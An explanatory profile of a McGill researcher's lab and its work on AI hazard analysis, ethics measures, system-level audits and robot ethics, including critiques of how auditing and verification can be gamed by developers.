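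Moon co-authored the studies below, but students and outside researchers led many of them. Shalaleh Rismani, her colleague from Generation R, came to McGill as a doctoral student and led most of the lab's work on safety engineering.

### Safety engineering for AI

Generation R's assessment for the safety regulator had depended largely on what employees happened to know or worry about. Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants use a more systematic method, called hazard analysis, to find the conditions in which a system could cause harm before it is deployed. Rismani and Moon began adapting safety engineering to AI in 2021, with a paper on how AI systems fail socially.

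In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. They asked how the practitioners handled these risks, then introduced two safety engineering methods and asked for their first impressions.

The older method, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), divides a system into parts or steps. For each one, engineers list the ways it could fail. They score every failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it would be, how likely it is and how hard it is to detect, and multiply the three scores. Suppose a bicycle maker gives a puncture 4 × 6 × 1 = 24 and a hidden crack in the fork 10 × 2 × 9 = 180. The crack gets attention first, although it is less likely. (The paper has the detection scale running the other way, which would make an obvious fault count as riskier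 than a hidden one.)

The newer method, System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the whole system, because an accident can happen even when every part works as intended. Analysts map who or what controls each process and what information the controller gets back, then look for ways the control could fail.

The researchers concluded that both methods could bring structure to disjointed and inconsistent risk assessments, but that companies would struggle to fit them into the industry's fast pace. However, these were first impressions from people who already worked on ethics and had not tried the methods for this study. Only two of the 30 participants were engineers, whose cooperation a company would need. The researchers recruited some participants through their own contacts, and four of the seven authors worked at Google.

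Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, then tried STPA on three AI systems. One was an early-warning system that a team in the Netherlands was designing for premature babies. It uses linear regression, a simple statistical method, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before clinicians suspect it. The analysis has four steps:

1. Identify what people could lose. Here, this included the baby's life or health, the physician's reputation and the patient's privacy. The analyst then defines the hazards that could lead to these losses, such as a model that performs too poorly, and marks out the parts of the system that someone can control.
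2. Draw a diagram of who controls what. During data collection, for example, the hospital's database manager is one of the people who control the dataset.
3. Look for unsafe actions. The system could give a false alarm, or the data team could choose the wrong clinical variables.
4. Work out how these actions could come about and lead to harm. A physician who doesn't understand why the alarm went off might order the wrong test.

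The second system was a program that adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes without human approval, and the third was the kind of image generator that artists use for storyboards. The researchers found that the four steps worked for all three, with some changes.

One change was to account for shifts in an AI system's role. The sepsis alert is supposed to advise physicians, but if a hospital requires them to use it, the alert starts to control what they do. The safety regulator's "mandatory" label had raised a similar problem. Another change was to consider how a system's abilities develop after release, since retraining or a new use can make existing safeguards inadequate. Rismani and colleagues put these changes into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

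Rismani carried out all three analyses and checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. This is good evidence that a trained analyst can apply the method to very different kinds of AI, but much weaker evidence that the method finds hazards that FMEA or interviews would miss. Testing that would require separate teams to analyse the same system with different methods. The effort is also a concern, since gathering information about the insulin program alone took monthly meetings for eight months.

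### What researchers measure

An analyst who has identified a hazard still needs a way to tell when the system is approaching it. In 2020, Rismani and Moon asked whether anyone can measure the ethics of an AI system, and how. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviews the measures that computing researchers had proposed, with 791 measures taken from 257 papers and sorted by 11 ethical principles. The team also released the collection as a dataset, which contains 12,067 data points according to Moon's Mila profile.

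About 90% of the measures concern just four principles: fairness (46.4%), transparency (21.1%), privacy (14.2%) and trust (10.6%). The rest cover seven other principles, including dignity, responsibility and sustainability. The researchers also found that 57.3% of the measures assess an AI system's model and 42.6% its output, compared with 25.4% for the user's interaction with the output and 16.2% for the data. Some measures assess more than one part of the system.

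A good result for one part of an AI system doesn't guarantee a good result for the whole. A system trained on a dataset that passes a fairness test can still be unfair, and an accurate model can still lead people to rely on it too much. Rismani and colleagues also distinguish measuring a hazard from measuring harm. The HONEST score, for example, measures the share of a language model's sentence completions that contain offensive content, not how that content affected anyone. The researchers found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of a single component to harm that users experienced.

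Only 26.9% of the measures included a criterion for interpreting the result. Under one familiar rule of thumb, the selection rate for a disadvantaged group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most advantaged group. If a bank approves 50% of applications from the most advantaged group, it should approve at least 40% from the disadvantaged group. Without such a threshold, a developer can keep reporting a number and never have to act on it.

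The review covers what researchers publish, so it doesn't show what companies do. A company may test its whole product without publishing the results, or it may not use any of the 791 measures. The main search ended in August 2023, before many current AI products existed. The researchers also excluded AI systems with a physical body, so the findings don't cover the robots that Moon studies.

### Auditing the whole system

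*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) argues that auditors have to examine how the parts of a system, including the people, work together. Its example is the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Investigators pointed to control software that went into service without adequate review after an update, and to pilots who lacked the training to counter its errors. Leah Davis of McGill led the review, which started with 4,259 documents, about a third of them duplicates, and kept 58 on AI audits that take this approach.

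The audits cover three kinds of connection. In a hospital, one auditor might check whether transferring patient records to a diagnostic model introduces errors. Another might study how physicians use the model's advice. A third might examine what happens when a chatbot summarizes a patient's record and a second AI system uses the summary to predict the patient's risk. Davis and colleagues found the least work on connections between AI systems, even though many companies now build products on another company's model.

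In aviation, auditors are independent, follow an established standard and test the whole system when the risk comes from the whole system. The researchers selected the 58 documents for meeting the last condition, but most of the audits had no independent outside auditor, and fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. Nearly two-thirds proposed an approach rather than applying an existing one.

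Many also measured the wrong thing. While 69% assessed technical performance, only six of the 58 checked whether the connected parts were compatible. For example, Davis and colleagues criticize DeGrave and colleagues for claiming to audit AI systems that classify melanoma when they measured only the models.

Like the review of ethics measures, this one relies mostly on academic work, so it may miss audits by companies or community groups. The team searched the databases in November 2024, almost two years before the review appeared, which is a long gap in a field where publications were increasing every year.

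The lab also has a project on AI ethics consultancies, the business Moon used to be in. Its members warn that audit reports can give clients a false sense of security because the industry has no standard for a good audit. Generation R's assessors also had no such standard to follow.

Outside auditors often can't get the data and models they need, and companies that refuse access commonly cite trade secrets, privacy or security. Some researchers have therefore developed cryptographic and statistical tools that let a company prove a specific claim about its AI while keeping the system private. In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue that these tools depend on flawed assumptions about how to turn a messy governance problem into a computation. Dishonest developers can exploit the resulting loopholes, and the proof may lead the public to trust them more.

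Suppose a company proves that its model scored 95% on a safety test. The proof may be mathematically perfect, but it will mislead customers if the company chose an easy test. It does still rule out a made-up score, so the argument is stronger against relying on such proofs alone than against using them at all. Tamara Paris, the lead author, and her colleagues don't reject verification either, and call for combining technical and non-technical methods.

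### Robots in homes and shops

Moon has also continued to work on robots. In 2021, Rhim, Cheng Lin and Moon presented a paper on the Roboethics to Design and Development competition (R2D2). Its stated purpose was to translate moral values into practice, as the Open Roboethics initiative had tried to do with its elevator robot. Moon and her colleagues also created a teaching module in which students consider how a robot should behave in everyday social dilemmas, and tried it with high school students in Montreal.

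One short rule summed up the elevator study, but a later study suggests such rules won't be enough for robots in the home. In *Understanding Social Appropriateness Perceptions in Secondary Users of Domestic Robots*, Moon and her co-authors describe a design workshop with 90 students from Mexico. Secondary users are people who don't own the robot but deal with it every day, such as an owner's children or housemates. The participants' judgements of what was appropriate depended on context, people's roles and relationships, and individual boundaries. The researchers concluded that designers should treat appropriateness as a matter of degree and expect owners and secondary users to disagree. The workshop was exploratory, though, and people may judge a robot differently once they live with one.

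Moon has also studied how robots affect customers. Machines make much of the food people buy, but usually out of sight. For *Would the Robot Cheapen Your Croissant?*, she and her colleagues tested, in an experiment outside the laboratory, whether people value an artisanal product less when they can see a robot handling it. They looked at participants' opinions of the food, the service and the brand.

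From 2020 to 2022, she was also part of a project led by Saibal Ray on using AI to guide convenience-store customers toward healthier food. Although most people would probably approve of the goal, customers may not notice that they are being influenced. Moon had raised the same concern about factories that speed up their workers by speeding up their robots. The project's plan lists privacy as a concern, but a system could protect customers' data perfectly and still steer them in ways they would object to.

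In *Responsible Humanoids: A Contradiction in Terms?*, Moon, Séverin Lemaignan and other researchers question the current enthusiasm for humanoid robots. They argue that engineers' fascination with the technical challenge has drawn attention away from what such robots could do to people's privacy, dignity and trust. The paper is a critique and doesn't report an experiment, but Moon's master's research had found little support for the idea that humanlike robots make better workmates.

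### Present posts and honours

On 20 November 2026, McGill University announced that Moon had received a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. The chairs, from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, provide long-term federal funding for research and for training students. Moon was one of six new chairholders, along with her McGill colleague David Meger.

CIFAR had probably chosen them at least a month earlier. The Montreal business school HEC Montréal had already reported six new chairs, presumably the same ones, in *Une chaire en IA Canada-CIFAR attribuée à Eva Portelance* (2026), dated 16 October. Neither announcement gives a start date for Moon's term.

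The chair is a significant honour, though not a rare one. There were 143 chairholders in May (Hemmadi, 2026, *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors*), and the government plans to increase the number to nearly 200 (University Affairs, 2026, *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization*). As a doctoral student, Moon had won a Vanier Scholarship and a best paper award.

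She remains a Core Academic Member of Mila, where she helped shape the Trustworthy and Responsible AI Learning (TRAIL) programme, which trains researchers and people in industry. Her Brussels profile says that her team's work contributed to Mila's process for assessing AI ethics and that students in Bangladesh have used it in roboethics projects. At McGill, she also belongs to the Centre for Intelligent Machines and the Bensadoun School of Retail Management.

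Her position at the Canadian Robotics Council is less clear. The Brussels profile calls her an executive member but also gives her old rank. McGill's announcement says she "has served" as co-chair of the council's research and training committee, which could mean a past or present role. It uses the same wording for her seat on the federal AI advisory council, which she left in 2021.

Moon currently leads a project on how AI regulation affects Canadian robotics, with funding from IVADO, a Montreal-based AI research consortium.
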